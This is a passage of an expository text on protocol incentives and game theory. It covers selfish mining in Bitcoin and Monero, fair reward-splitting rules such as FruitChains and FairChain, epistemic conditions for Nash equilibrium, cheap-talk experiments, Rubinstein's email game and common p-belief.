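The table shows how often each state occurs in the long run for a pool with 40% of the computing power and $\gamma = 0$, the worst case for the pool when there is a tie.

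| State | Share of the time | If the pool finds the next block | If another miner finds it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No lead | 41.0% | pool hides it, lead of 1 | others earn 1 |
| Lead of 1 | 16.4% | pool hides it, lead of 2 | pool publishes, tie |
| Tie | 9.8% | pool earns 2 | others earn 2 |
| Lead of 2 | 10.9% | pool hides it, lead of 3 | pool publishes both and earns 2 |
| Lead of 3 or more | 21.9% | lead grows by 1 | pool publishes one and earns 1 |

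The percentages follow because, in the long run, the lead must rise from one level to the next as often as it falls back. A 40% pool finds two blocks for every three the others find, so each lead is two thirds as common as the lead one block smaller.

Of every 1,000 blocks, the pool finds 400 and the others find 600. Multiplying each state's frequency by what each side earns in it shows that about 341 of the pool's blocks and 364 of the others' blocks survive. The pool therefore loses about 59 blocks by mining selfishly, but the others lose about 236. The pool's share of the accepted chain is 341 out of 705, or 48.4%.

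For a pool with a fraction $\alpha$ of the computing power, where $\alpha$ is below one half, the same calculation gives the share of accepted blocks as

$$R(\alpha, \gamma) = \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)^2\big(4\alpha + \gamma(1-2\alpha)\big) - \alpha^3}{1 - \alpha\big(1 + (2-\alpha)\alpha\big)}.$$

### How large the pool must be

An honest pool gets a share equal to $\alpha$, so selfish mining pays when $R$ is greater than $\alpha$. Solving this inequality gives

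$$\frac{1-\gamma}{3-2\gamma} < \alpha < \frac{1}{2}.$$

With $\gamma = 0$, a pool breaks even at one third of the computing power, where it gets one third of the blocks whether or not it mines selfishly. A 25% pool that mines selfishly would get only about 19.5% of the blocks, because it seldom builds a lead of two and often loses the block it was hiding. The 40% pool gets 48.4%.

The break-even size falls to one quarter when $\gamma$ is one half. It falls to zero when $\gamma$ is 1, because every other miner then backs the pool's block in a tie and the pool never loses a block.

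Eyal and Sirer thought a pool could push $\gamma$ close to 1 by connecting many computers to the network that do no mining and only listen for new blocks. As soon as one of them detected a rival block, it would pass on the pool's hidden block instead. To prevent this, they proposed a small change to the protocol that would make miners who know of two branches of equal length choose between them at random. This fixes $\gamma$ at one half and the break-even size at one quarter.

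They also warned that a successful pool would grow. Above the break-even size, each member earns more as the pool gets larger, so revenue-maximising miners would join and existing members would welcome them. Once the pool had a majority, it would no longer need to hide blocks, because it could ignore everyone else's and still have the longest chain.

### Better deviations

Selfish mining may not be a pool's best deviation, so Sapirshtein and colleagues searched for the best one. At each step in their model, the attacker can give up its own branch, publish enough blocks to overtake the public chain, publish just enough to create a tie, or wait. Their algorithm finds a strategy as close to optimal as desired and computes an upper limit on what any strategy in the model can earn.

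The best strategies earn only a little more than selfish mining. With $\gamma = 0$, an attacker with exactly one third of the computing power gets 33.7% of the blocks instead of 33.3%, so the true break-even size is slightly below one third. The extra profit comes partly from continuing to mine on a secret branch that has fallen behind, in the hope of catching up. An attacker may therefore want to break the longest-chain rule as well as the rule to publish blocks immediately, which contradicts the earlier result that following the longest chain is an equilibrium.

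The algorithm also showed that the proposal to break ties at random would block one way for an attacker to win ties but open another. Under the existing rule, miners ignore a branch if they have already heard of another of the same length, so an attacker can only force a tie with a block prepared in advance. Under the random rule, an attacker who has fallen behind can find a block later, draw level and still attract half of the other miners. The break-even size for the best strategy is then 23.2% instead of 25%.

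All these thresholds assume that blocks reach everyone instantly. Sapirshtein and colleagues proved that once messages take any time to arrive, a miner of any size has some deviation that beats honest mining. Delays sometimes split the chain by accident. Suppose a miner has built $k-1$ blocks on one branch while the others have built $k$ on another. Under the protocol, the miner should give up its branch and lose all $k-1$ blocks. It could instead hold out for one more block. If it finds the next two blocks quickly enough, it saves its whole branch, and if it fails, the others gain one extra block. The prize grows with $k$, but the chance of success and the loss from failing do not, so holding out is worthwhile if $k$ is large enough.

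A miner with 10% of the computing power has about a 1% chance of finding the next two blocks, and for such a miner the inequality in the proof holds when $k$ is 10. But accidental splits happened only about once in 60 blocks in 2013, and one lasting ten blocks would be extremely rare. Sapirshtein and colleagues did not calculate how much a miner could gain from such deviations. The result rules out an exact Nash equilibrium, but honest mining by a small miner may still be an ε-equilibrium with a tiny ε.

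### Share of blocks or income

The formula for $R$ gives the pool's share of accepted blocks, but the pool's ability to pay for electricity depends on how many coins it earns. In the example with 1,000 blocks, the 40% pool gets 341 blocks by selfish mining and would have got 400 by mining honestly. Its share rises from 40% to 48.4%, but its income over that time falls by 15%.

The difficulty adjustment turns the larger share into a larger income. Selfish mining wastes blocks, so the accepted chain grows more slowly, and the network responds by making the puzzle easier. Suppose our 40% pool starts selfish mining just after an adjustment. The next 2,016 accepted blocks take about 20 days instead of 14. The pool earns 975 of them, but it would have earned 1,144 in the same 20 days by mining honestly. After the adjustment, blocks arrive every ten minutes again, and the pool earns 975 every 14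 days instead of 806. Compared with honest mining, the pool loses 169 blocks in the first 20 days and regains them in the next 14, so it profits after about 34 days, as long as nobody responds.

In *Coalition-Safe Equilibria with Virtual Payoffs*, Kiayias and Stouka (2020) use this distinction to explain why earlier researchers reached opposite conclusions about Bitcoin. They compare several payoffs for a group of miners acting together, with and without difficulty adjustment.

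| Payoff | Fixed difficulty | Adjusting difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total rewards, or total rewards minus costs | honest mining is an approximate equilibrium | honest mining is not an equilibrium |
| Share of all rewards | honest mining is not an equilibrium | honest mining is not an equilibrium |

The positive result holds even if the group includes all but one of the participants. When the payoff subtracts costs, it also requires mining costs to be low enough relative to the reward. The result holds because the number of blocks a group finds depends only on its computing power, not on which chain it extends, so hiding a block cannot produce more blocks but can make the group lose one. The equilibrium is approximate because honest miners also lose a few blocks to accidental splits, and the approximation improves as the time between blocks grows relative to the time it takes to send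 a message.

Kiayias and Stouka assume that the group fixes its membership and its spending at the start, and that its messages always arrive first. The last assumption corresponds to $\gamma = 1$, which favours the deviators and explains why the result for shares is so bad. Each block the group finds can displace at most one honest block, so a group that finds 25 of every 100 blocks can at most reduce the others' blocks from 75 to 50, which gives it a third of the chain. Sapirshtein and colleagues proved that this limit, $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, applies to every strategy in their model, and that an attacker can reach it when $\gamma = 1$.

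Which payoff matters depends on how long a miner plans to mine. Someone who rents computers for a week will probably leave before the difficulty changes, so they should care about income at the current difficulty. For them, honest mining is close to optimal. A pool that expects to operate for years can treat its share as a good proxy for its income. A claim that Bitcoin is incentive compatible therefore needs to specify the period over which payoffs are counted, as well as the moves miners can make.

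### Qubic's campaign against Monero

In August 2025 Qubic, a blockchain network that directs miners' computing power to outside tasks, began a public campaign against Monero, a mined cryptocurrency that hides who receives the rewards. Qubic described the campaign as a 51% takeover and a demonstration of selfish mining. Lee and Kim (2025) tested both descriptions against the record in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*.

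Lee and Kim first had to work out which blocks were Qubic's. They collected accepted and rejected blocks from Monero computers, queried Qubic's pool every five seconds to see which block its miners were working on, and got another dataset from Monero users who had been monitoring Qubic's network. After each week, Qubic also published keys that let others confirm which rewards it had received. Lee and Kim attributed 13,782 of 58,944 observed blocks to Qubic. Of the 13,000 blocks in their initial list, 12,989 also appeared in the users' independent dataset.

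Qubic found an average of 23.4% of the blocks over the study period, and its share exceeded 50% only for stretches of a few hours or less. To find the times when Qubic was withholding blocks, Lee and Kim looked for periods of at least four hours with two or more rejected blocks in each hour. They identified ten such periods, in which Qubic found an average of 28.33% of all blocks.

They estimated that $\gamma$ was close to zero. Qubic's blocks tended to reach other computers after the competing blocks, even though Qubic's had earlier timestamps. At that value of $\gamma$, the formula predicts that a miner with 28.33% of the computing power will get 24.56% of accepted blocks by selfish mining. Qubic got 25.75%, slightly more than predicted but less than it would have got by mining honestly.

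Monero adjusts its difficulty much more often than Bitcoin does, so a selfish miner can benefit from lower difficulty sooner, for example by alternating between withholding blocks and mining honestly. Lee and Kim estimated this benefit by calculating what the difficulty would have been if the chain had kept growing at its normal speed. In the gaps after the ten periods, the lower difficulty earned Qubic the equivalent of about 462 extra blocks. Over the periods and gaps together, Qubic still earned 11,045 blocks, 4.0% fewer than the 11,505 it would have earned by mining honestly with the same estimated computing power.

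The campaign supports the theory in one respect, since a miner of this size with poor connections should lose money by selfish mining, and Qubic did. It is a weaker test of the prediction that larger miners profit. Qubic found more than a third of the blocks in five of the ten periods, but each of these had only 132 to 617 accepted blocks, so luck could have had a large effect. Poor execution also reduced Qubic's share of accepted blocks. In the period when it found the largest share of blocks, 38%, the formula predicts that it would get about 44% of accepted blocks, but it got 28%. Several times in that period, its miners found two blocks on top of the same earlier block, so Qubic's own blocks competed with each other. Lee and Kim suspect a coordination failure.

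(The figures rest on estimates. Nobody outside Qubic could measure its computing power directly, so Lee and Kim inferred it from the blocks they observed, and some rejected blocks may have escaped them. They repeated the analysis with 80 different definitions of a withholding period, and Qubic's income during those periods was below the honest level in every case.)

The other players also had moves that the theory leaves out, since Eyal and Sirer assume that everyone outside the pool keeps following the protocol. Monero users monitored Qubic's internal messages, reconstructed some of its hidden blocks and tried to publish them before Qubic did. Qubic responded by encrypting the messages, and later by leaving transactions out of the data it shared with its own miners, so that outsiders could not rebuild a block in time. Lee and Kim could not determine whether the users' efforts reduced Qubic's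 income, or whether Qubic cared much about mining income, since it may have had other motives, such as publicity.

### Limiting what any deviation can earn

A designer can respond to selfish mining by finding each profitable move and blocking it, as Eyal and Sirer tried to do with random tie-breaking, or by changing the rewards so that no move can earn much more than honest mining. In *Optimal Reward Allocation via Proportional Splitting*, Aumayr, Avarikioti and colleagues (2026) explain how the second method works, following an approach that Rafael Pass and Elaine Shi introduced in 2017 with a protocol called FruitChains.

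Suppose a coalition has a fraction $\rho$ of the computing power, and the total rewards over some long period are a fixed amount $V$. Call the reward rule fair to within $\delta$ if the coalition receives at least $(1-\delta)\rho V$ when it follows the protocol, and at most $(1+\delta)\rho V$ whatever it does. By deviating, the coalition can then multiply its income by at most

$$\frac{(1+\delta)\rho V}{(1-\delta)\rho V} = \frac{1+\delta}{1-\delta} \le 1 + 3\delta \quad \text{when } \delta < 0.3.$$

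Honest mining is therefore a 3δ-equilibrium, even against coalitions, where 3δ is now a proportion of the honest payoff and not a fixed amount. If $\delta$ is 0.1 and $V$ is 1,000, a coalition with 30% of the computing power gets at least 270 by following the protocol and at most 330 by deviating, a gain of at most about 22%.

The argument requires only a proof that the reward rule is fair whatever the coalition does, not a list of possible deviations. Since $V$ is fixed, it makes no difference whether the coalition cares about its share or its income. However, the argument assumes that miners care only about the money they receive from the system. If a miner can gain in some other way from disrupting the currency, the bound on rewards does not limit its total payoff.

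FruitChains achieves fairness by rewarding miners for solving easier puzzles, whose solutions are called fruits. Miners find fruits much more often than blocks, so the number of fruits a miner finds measures its computing power more accurately. A selfish miner can still push an honest miner's block out of the chain, but the honest miner's fruits remain valid for a while, and someone else can record them in a later block. Kiayias and Stouka proved that honest mining under FruitChains is an approximate equilibrium for shares of the rewards, against any coalition with less than half of the computing power. For total rewards minus costs, the result holds even against a coalition of all but one of the participants.

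This guarantee takes effect slowly because honest fruits need time to get past a coalition that is trying to keep them out, so miners must wait days before their rewards are final. The proof also requires a stretch of the chain that doubles in length each time $\delta$ is halved. Aumayr and colleagues designed a different rule, FairChain, which also records solutions to easier puzzles. It divides the reward at each position in the chain among everyone who did work there, including the finders of rejected blocks, in proportion to that work. A selfish miner who pushes out an honest block therefore no longer takes away all of its finder's reward.

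FairChain has the same kind of theoretical guarantee as FruitChains when its waiting periods are long. Aumayr and colleagues also computed the attacker's best strategy for a short wait, with rewards final after six blocks. An attacker needed more than 38% of the computing power to earn more than its fair share, compared with 35% under the next-best rule. At 38%, the attacker would have received more than half of all rewards under either Bitcoin's rule or FruitChains with the same short wait. The 38% figure is less general than the proof, because it comes from a search over four particular moves: giving up a branch, waiting, creating a tie and overtaking the public chain. One live blockchain has adopted the FairChain reward rule.

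## How participants could know that the others will follow

Even if the designer has considered every possible move, the Nash condition assumes that the others will follow the protocol. Unless following is a dominant strategy, whether participants have reason to follow depends on what they know or believe about one another.

### What participants need to know

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, asked what players must know for their choices to form an equilibrium. They begin with a simple case. Suppose each player is rational, knows their own payoffs and knows what the others will choose. Each player then picks a best response to the others' actual choices, so the choices form a Nash equilibrium by definition. Nobody has to know the others' payoffs, or even whether the others are rational. (A player counts as knowing something if they give it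 a probability of 1.)

The result applies to bad equilibria as well as good ones. If each of the ten participants with the shared record knows that the other nine will stay out, all ten stay out.

The simple case requires only mutual knowledge of the choices, meaning that everyone knows them, and not common knowledge, where everyone also knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end. Many game theorists had written that equilibrium analysis depends on common knowledge, and Aumann and Brandenburger had each written something similar.

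Two players each choose C or D. Each gets 2 if both choose C, 1 if both choose D, and 0 if they choose differently. Each player is one of three types, where a type is an action together with beliefs about the other player. The table applies to both players.

| Type | Action | What this type believes about the other | Best action given those beliefs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C1 | C | equally likely to be C1 or D1 | C |
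| D1 | D | equally likely to be C1 or D2 | C |
| D2 | D | equally likely to be D1 or D2 | D |

Type D1 is irrational, because it expects 1/2 from D and could expect 1 from C.

Suppose that Rowena and Colin are both D2. Each is certain that the other will choose D, and each is right. D is the best response to D, so they are in equilibrium. This holds even though Rowena doesn't know that Colin is rational or that he knows what she will do. She thinks there is an even chance that he is D1, who would be irrational and would think she might choose C. Both choosing D is the worse of the two pure equilibria, since each would get 2 if both chose C.

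Participants are rarely certain what others will do, so Aumann and Brandenburger also consider players who have only a conjecture, a probability for each thing the others might do. Their Theorem A covers two players. If both know the game's payoffs and each other's conjectures, and know that both are rational, then the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. A mixed strategy here represents one player's uncertainty about the other, so neither player has to randomize. To prove the theorem, suppose Colin thinks Rowena might choose some action. He knows that she is rational, what her payoffs are and what she expects of him, so that action must be a best response to what she expects. The same reasoning applies to Rowena's view of Colin.

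A person can know what someone else thinks about them. Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a woman buying a car who knows the statistics the salesman has about how customers bargain. She therefore knows what he expects of her, though he may not know that she knows.

With three or more players, their Theorem B needs stronger conditions. The payoffs and everyone's rationality must still be mutual knowledge, but the conjectures must now be common knowledge. The players must also have a common prior, meaning that their probabilities differ only because they have received different information. The other players then agree about what any given player is likely to do, and these shared conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

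One reason for the stronger conditions is that a player may think the others' choices are linked. Suppose Rowena can take a safe action that pays 1, or a risky one that pays 1 only if Colin and a third player, Matt, make matching choices. She thinks each of them is equally likely to go either way but is sure that they will match, so she is willing to take the risky action. If Colin and Matt chose independently, they would match only half the time, and the risky action would be worth 1/2. Aumann and Brandenburger construct a game like this in which all three players are rational, and it is common knowledge that each player thinks the other two are each equally likely to choose either action. But it is not an equilibrium for all three to choose by independent coin tosses, because Rowena would switch to the safe action.

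### What common knowledge of rationality implies

Participants might try to work out what the others will do by reasoning about their rationality. In 1984 Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently studied how far this reasoning can go. Dekel and Gul summarise the result in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*. If rationality is common knowledge, players will choose strategies that survive the repeated deletion of strongly dominated ones. A strategy is strongly dominated if another one gives a higher payoff whatever the others do. The strategies that remain are called rationalizable.

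Sometimes only one strategy per player remains. Suppose following the protocol costs three of the ten participants 4 each instead of 1. The reward is 3, so these three will never follow. The other seven can work this out if they know that the three are rational and what their costs are. The record needs eight followers, so it cannot work, and the seven stay out as well.

With the original costs, this reasoning does not settle what participants will do, because neither strategy is dominated. Suppose five participants are certain that all the others will follow and that everyone expects this, while the other five are certain that no one else will follow and that everyone expects that. All ten choose rationally given their beliefs, and each is sure that the others do so. The five followers still lose 1 each, because the record fails. Common knowledge of rationality therefore allows an outcome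 that is not an equilibrium.

Theorem B rules out such clashes by assuming a common prior and common knowledge of the conjectures. Dekel and Gul were dissatisfied with this justification of Nash equilibrium, partly because they doubted that a common prior is a reasonable assumption. In *Mutual knowledge of rationality and correct beliefs in n-person games*, Ismail (2022) points out that nobody has explained how players arrive at a common prior before they play.

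Ismail also argues that, in some games, players cannot all know that everyone is rational and that everyone's beliefs are correct. Suppose two people want to meet at one of two places but disagree about which is better. If each knows that the other will predict their choice correctly and go to the same place, each should go to their own favourite. They then go to different places, so both predictions are wrong.

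The argument assumes that the other person's prediction would be correct whichever place one chose. Dekel and Gul had earlier objected to this type of assumption, arguing that a player who considers departing from a predicted choice can't assume that the prediction will change to match. If Ann expects Bob at the station because he expects her there, she should compare going to the station with going somewhere else while he waits at the station. On this reading, the two kinds of knowledge are compatible, but neither person can use them to work out which place to choose.

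### Promises

Participants could also tell one another that they will follow the protocol. If an equilibrium is a self-enforcing agreement, as Holt and Roth describe it, a promise to play one should be believable. Robert Aumann disputed this in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), using a game in which two players each choose between cooperating and playing safe. The table gives one player's payoffs, and the other player's are the same with the roles reversed.

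| | The other cooperates | The other plays safe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | 9 | 0 |
| Play safe | 8 | 7 |

Both players cooperating is an equilibrium, and so is both playing safe. Suppose the players agree to cooperate. A player who still intends to play safe also gains from making the promise, because they get 8 if the other cooperates and 7 if not. Each player wants the other to cooperate, whatever they plan to do themselves, so Aumann concluded that the agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do".

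The doubts matter because cooperating is risky. If the other player cooperates with probability $p$, the expected payoff is $9p$ from cooperating and $8p + 7(1-p)$ from playing safe. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile only if $p$ is at least 7/8.

Joseph Farrell replied that the argument is compelling if players choose their move before sending a message, but less clear if they send the message first. Someone who expects the other player to believe a promise does best by keeping it, because that earns 9 and breaking it earns 8. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested both orders with 252 people in Barcelona. They played ten rounds in changing pairs, using Aumann's payoffs and two variants in which a lone cooperator got more than nothing. One player in each pair could send a written note about what they intended to do.

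When the sender wrote the note before choosing, both players cooperated 86% of the time, compared with 16% when nobody could send notes. When the sender chose first and wrote the note afterwards, both cooperated 38% of the time. Habitual honesty alone does not explain the cooperation, because in a Prisoner's Dilemma senders promised to cooperate 79% of the time, but both players cooperated only 2% of the time.

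Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, had found more support for Aumann. In their experiment, the two players announced their intentions at the same time. In a game with the same structure as Aumann's, both players in 130 pairs said they would cooperate, but only 32 of those pairs did. In a second game, the safe choice paid the same whatever the other player did, so someone planning to play safe had nothing to gain from a false promise. In that game, 137 of the 148 pairs who said they would cooperate did so.

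Charness then used the payoffs from Clark and colleagues' Aumann-type game with a single written note, and both players cooperated 84% of the time, so the payoffs can't explain the whole difference. The number of messages, the use of pen and paper, and the people taking part may all have mattered. The experiments show that promises can change behaviour even where Aumann's argument applies, but a designer can't tell from the payoffs how much they will.

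With the original payments, the ten participants face a game like the second Manchester game. Someone who stays out gets 0 whatever the others do, so they have no reason to encourage the others to follow. A promise to follow is therefore fairly credible. If the funder instead pays all ten whenever the record works, a participant who plans to stay out gets 3 as long as at least eight others follow. That participant gains by promising to follow and persuading the others to follow, which is the problem Aumann described.

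### Conventions, focal points and learning

People often coordinate without any promises. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2003) discusses the philosopher David Hume's example of two men rowing a boat. Rowing is worthwhile for each only if the other rows, and they manage it by convention. The philosopher David Lewis developed this idea in *Convention* (1969), which describes a convention as a regular pattern of behaviour that people keep to because they expect others to, as when everyone in a country drives on the same side of the road. Past behaviour leads people to expect that others will follow, as the Nash condition requires.

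Participants in a new protocol have no past behaviour to base their expectations on. Thomas Schelling suggested another source of expectations in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Other places and times would have worked as well, but these stood out, and Schelling called such choices focal points. A published protocol can be a focal point because it is the one set of instructions that every participant has seen.

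In Bitcoin, blocks outside the accepted chain earn nothing, so each miner wants to build where the others are building and needs some way to know where that will be. Kroll, Davey and Felten found that following the longest chain is an equilibrium, but they also found infinitely many equilibria in which miners do something else. *The Blockchain Folk Theorem* (2019), by Bruno Biais and co-authors, reaches a similar conclusion. Its model has an equilibrium in which everyone mines on the longest chain and the chain never splits, but it also has equilibria in which miners abandon blocks, and some in which two rival chains persist.

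Miners could abandon blocks in equilibrium. Suppose they all expect one another to discard the last three blocks at noon tomorrow and continue from an earlier one. If a small miner kept working on the old branch alone, its branch would soon fall behind and its blocks would earn nothing. Its best response is to switch with the others, even if it found one of the three blocks.

Miners did something similar in March 2013. A new version of the Bitcoin software accepted a block that older versions rejected, which split the chain in two. The branch built with the new version was longer, but the developers asked miners to return to the old version, and enough did for the shorter branch to overtake the longer one. For a few hours, the developers' request was a stronger focal point than the longest-chain rule.

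Participants might also learn what to expect by playing repeatedly. Suppose each of the ten participants expects the others to do today what they did yesterday. If eight or more followed yesterday, everyone follows today. If six or fewer did, nobody does. If exactly seven did, those seven each saw only six others following, so they stop. The other three each saw seven followers, so they start. That leaves three followers today and none tomorrow. Learning this way leads to an equilibrium, but which one depends on how many participants followed on the first day. If each participant tossed a coin on the first day, the chance of at least eight followers would be about 5%.

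Laboratory groups can also learn the wrong equilibrium. In Charness's games without notes, the share of cooperative choices fell from 55–60% in the first two rounds to 35–40% in the last two. In one game run by Clark and colleagues, half the players cooperated in the first round and none did after the sixth. Group size may matter too. Charness cites an experiment by John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil (1990) in which small fixed groups learned to reach the best outcome but large groups did not.

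Experience also doesn't show participants what the others plan to do in situations that have not arisen. When a network has run smoothly for years, its participants have good evidence of how the others behave on ordinary days, but much weaker evidence of whether they would follow the recovery instructions after a serious failure.

### How likely compliance has to be

All these sources of expectations leave some doubt, but a participant can have reason to follow without being certain that the others will. In the ten-participant example, let $q$ be the probability that at least seven of the other nine follow. The expected payoff from following is $3q - 1$, so following is worthwhile if $q$ is at least one third.

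This is more demanding than it sounds, because $q$ is the probability that all seven of the others follow. If they decide independently and each follows with probability $r$, the results are as follows.

| Chance that each of the others follows | Chance that at least seven of the nine follow | Average payoff from following |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 9% | −0.73 |
| 60% | 23% | −0.30 |
| 70% | 46% | 0.39 |
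| 80% | 74% | 1.21 |
| 90% | 95% | 1.84 |

The break-even value of $r$ is about 0.65, the same probability as in the mixed equilibrium. A participant who thinks each of the others is only slightly more likely than not to follow should therefore stay out.

A designer can lower this figure. Doubling the reward to 6 halves the required value of $q$ to one sixth, but reduces the break-even $r$ only to about 0.56. Keeping the reward at 3 and redesigning the record to work with six followers instead of eight reduces the break-even $r$ to about 0.43. In this example, tolerating more absences lowers the break-even $r$ more than doubling the reward does.

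These figures depend on the others deciding independently. If the others will either all follow or all stay out, it is enough for each to follow with probability one third. If exactly six of the nine will follow, but nobody knows which six, each follows with probability two thirds and the record never works. So a survey showing that 67% of participants intend to comply would not be enough to decide whether to join them.

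Morris, Rob and Shin (1995), in *p-Dominance and Belief Potential*, introduced a measure of how confident players must be that the others will follow an equilibrium. An equilibrium is $p$-dominant if each player's strategy is a best response to any belief that assigns probability at least $p$ to all the others playing their equilibrium strategies, even if the remaining probability falls on whatever is worst for the player. If $p$ is small, following the equilibrium is a best response even for a player who has a lot of doubt that the others will.

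Every Nash equilibrium is 1-dominant, because each player's strategy is a best response if they are certain the others will play theirs. An equilibrium in dominant strategies is 0-dominant, because its strategies are best responses whatever the players believe. For the ten participants, "everyone follows" is 1/3-dominant. "Nobody follows" is 2/3-dominant, since a participant who thinks there is more than a one-third chance that the others will follow would want to join them. In Aumann's game, cooperation is 7/8-dominant and playing safe is 1/8-dominant.

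### The electronic mail game

Participants may also doubt what others will do because they are unsure what the others know. Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that a tiny doubt of this kind can make cooperation impossible. The following version simplifies the payoffs.

Ann and Bob can each act or stay out. Conditions are good with probability 99% and bad otherwise. If conditions are good and both act, each gets 2. Anyone who acts alone, or acts in bad conditions, loses 3. Anyone who stays out gets 0. Acting is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of success is at least 60%, because $2 \times 0.6 - 3 \times 0.4 = 0$.

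Only Ann can see the conditions. If they are good, her computer automatically sends a message to Bob's. His computer confirms that it received the message, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does. Ann and Bob each see how many messages their own computer sent, then decide whether to act.

If conditions are bad, Ann stays out.

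If Bob's computer has received nothing, either conditions are bad, which had a probability of 1%, or they are good and Ann's first message got lost, which had a probability of 0.99%. Bad conditions are therefore slightly more likely, at 50.25%, so Bob's chance of success is below 50% and he stays out.

Suppose Ann's computer sent one message and received no reply. Either her message got lost, or Bob's reply did. His reply could get lost only if her message had arrived, so it is again slightly more likely, at 50.25%, that her message got lost. If it did, Bob received nothing, and he stays out for the reason just given. Ann's chance of success is therefore below 50%, so she stays out even though she knows that conditions are good.

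Suppose Bob's computer received one message, replied and got nothing back. His reply is slightly more likely to have been lost than Ann's next message. If his reply was lost, Ann is in the position just described and stays out. So Bob stays out too, even though he knows that conditions are good and that Ann knows it.

The same step works for any number of messages, so Ann and Bob never act. When conditions are good, their computers send 100 messages on average, and there is an 82% chance that at least the first 20 arrive. Once 20 have arrived, each knows that the other knows that conditions are good, and so on through many layers. If it were common knowledge that conditions are good, both acting would be an equilibrium.

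Rubinstein called the example paradoxical, and few people would expect Ann and Bob to stay out after 20 confirmations. But Morris (2000), in *Faulty Communication*, found that the failure persists when messages are timed more realistically, and when there are more than two players who meet in public but never all together.

The confirmations cause the problem. If the computers sent only Ann's first message, Ann could act whenever conditions are good, and Bob could act whenever he received the message. This would be an equilibrium, because Ann would have a 99% chance of success and Bob would be certain of it. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* describes another solution, in which a mediator tells both players about the conditions. If the mediator's messages to Ann and Bob each have a 1% chance of getting lost, anyone who receives one can be 99% sure that the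 other did too, which is more than enough for both to act.

The failure also depends on how much a participant loses by acting alone. If the loss were 1 instead of 3, Bob would need only a one-third chance of success to act. He would act even without receiving a message, because the probability of good conditions would still be 49.75%. Ann could then act whenever conditions were good.

### Common p-belief

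The email game suggests that counting layers of knowledge is a poor way to measure how close people are to common knowledge. Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, proposed a different measure. Say that a group $p$-believes a fact when each member gives it a probability of $p$ or more. The fact is common $p$-belief if the group $p$-believes it, also $p$-believes that the group $p$-believes it, and so on without end. With $p = 1$, this is essentially common knowledge.

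Common $p$-belief can be checked with two conditions instead of an endless list. An event is $p$-evident if, whenever it happens, everyone gives it a probability of at least $p$. A fact is common $p$-belief if a $p$-evident event is happening and, whenever that event happens, everyone gives the fact a probability of at least $p$.

With a single message from Ann to Bob, the event "conditions are good and the message arrived" is 0.99-evident, because when it happens, Bob is certain of it and Ann gives it a probability of 99%. So the good conditions are common 0.99-belief. If confirmations can go back and forth without limit, the good conditions are never common $p$-belief for any $p$ of one half or more. Morris (1999) shows this in *Approximate common knowledge revisited* with an example of the same structure, and notes that giving people more information can reduce the degree of common $p$-belief.

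The measure can be combined with $p$-dominance. Kajii and Morris (1995), in *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information*, explain that if an equilibrium is $p$-dominant when everyone knows the payoffs, then for any $p$-evident event during which those payoffs hold, the game with uncertain payoffs has an equilibrium in which everyone plays their part in the $p$-dominant one throughout that event.

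Suppose the funder emails all ten participants to confirm that the reward is 3, and each email has a 95% chance of arriving. Anyone who receives it can be 63% sure ($0.95^9$) that all the others did too, so the event "all ten received the email" is 0.63-evident. "Everyone follows" requires a probability of only one third, so there is an equilibrium in which all ten follow whenever all ten have the email. They could still all ignore the email and stay out, so it only ensures that doubts about what the others know do not rule out following.

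Kajii and Morris also looked for equilibria that survive whenever the payoffs are very likely to be as described, however information is spread among the players. They proved that a $p$-dominant equilibrium does so if the players' values of $p$ add up to less than 1. Two players who each need one third meet this condition, which explains why Ann and Bob could cooperate when the loss from acting alone was only 1. Ten participants who each need one third do not meet it, since their values add up to 3.33.

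The ten participants are vulnerable to small private errors about the reward. Carlsson and van Damme (1991), in *Equilibrium Selection in Stag Hunt Games*, study games with a safe option and a risky one that pays more when more people choose it. One of their methods assumes that players are slightly uncertain about the payoffs. Suppose the reward could be anything from 0 to 10, and each participant sees it with a small error of their own. Anyone who sees a reward clearly below 1 stays out, because it would not cover the cost. This affects people who see slightly more than 1, since they think some of the others may have seen less and will stay out.

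The boundary, below which anyone who sees a lower reward is sure to stay out, stops rising at a reward of about 3.33. A participant whose estimate is at the boundary is equally likely to have any rank among the ten, so the number of others above the boundary is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 9. The chance that it is at least seven is therefore 3/10. Following is worthwhile only if 3/10 of the reward covers the cost of 1, which requires a reward of at least 10/3.

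A reward of 3 is below this, so nobody follows, even if every estimate is accurate to within a cent. If the funder announces the reward to all ten participants at once, so that it is common knowledge, "everyone follows" is an equilibrium again.

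## When some participants do not follow: faults, sabotage and coalitions

Participants who expect others to follow a protocol rarely expect all of them to. In a large network some computers will break down, some people will try to do damage, and some will act together. The Nash condition covers none of these cases, because it concerns a change in one participant's strategy while everyone else follows the protocol.

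Halpern (2008), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, describes a game in which each player chooses 0 or 1. If all choose 0, each gets 1. If exactly two choose 1, those two get 2 and the rest get nothing. In every other case, nobody gets anything. All choosing 0 is a Nash equilibrium, since switching alone cuts a player's payoff from 1 to 0, but any two players who switch together double their payoffs.

In the other game, a group sits down to bargain. If everyone stays at the table, each gets 2. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get nothing. No group can gain by leaving, because nobody can get more than 2. But a single departure, for whatever reason, reduces the payoff of everyone who stays from 2 to 0.

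People do things that a designer's assumed payoffs don't predict. Halpern reports that almost 70% of users on the file-sharing network Gnutella shared no files, as expected given that sharing uses bandwidth and can attract lawsuits. Yet the top 1% of sharing machines supplied nearly half of all responses. Their owners may have enjoyed providing music to others.

### Resilience, immunity and robustness

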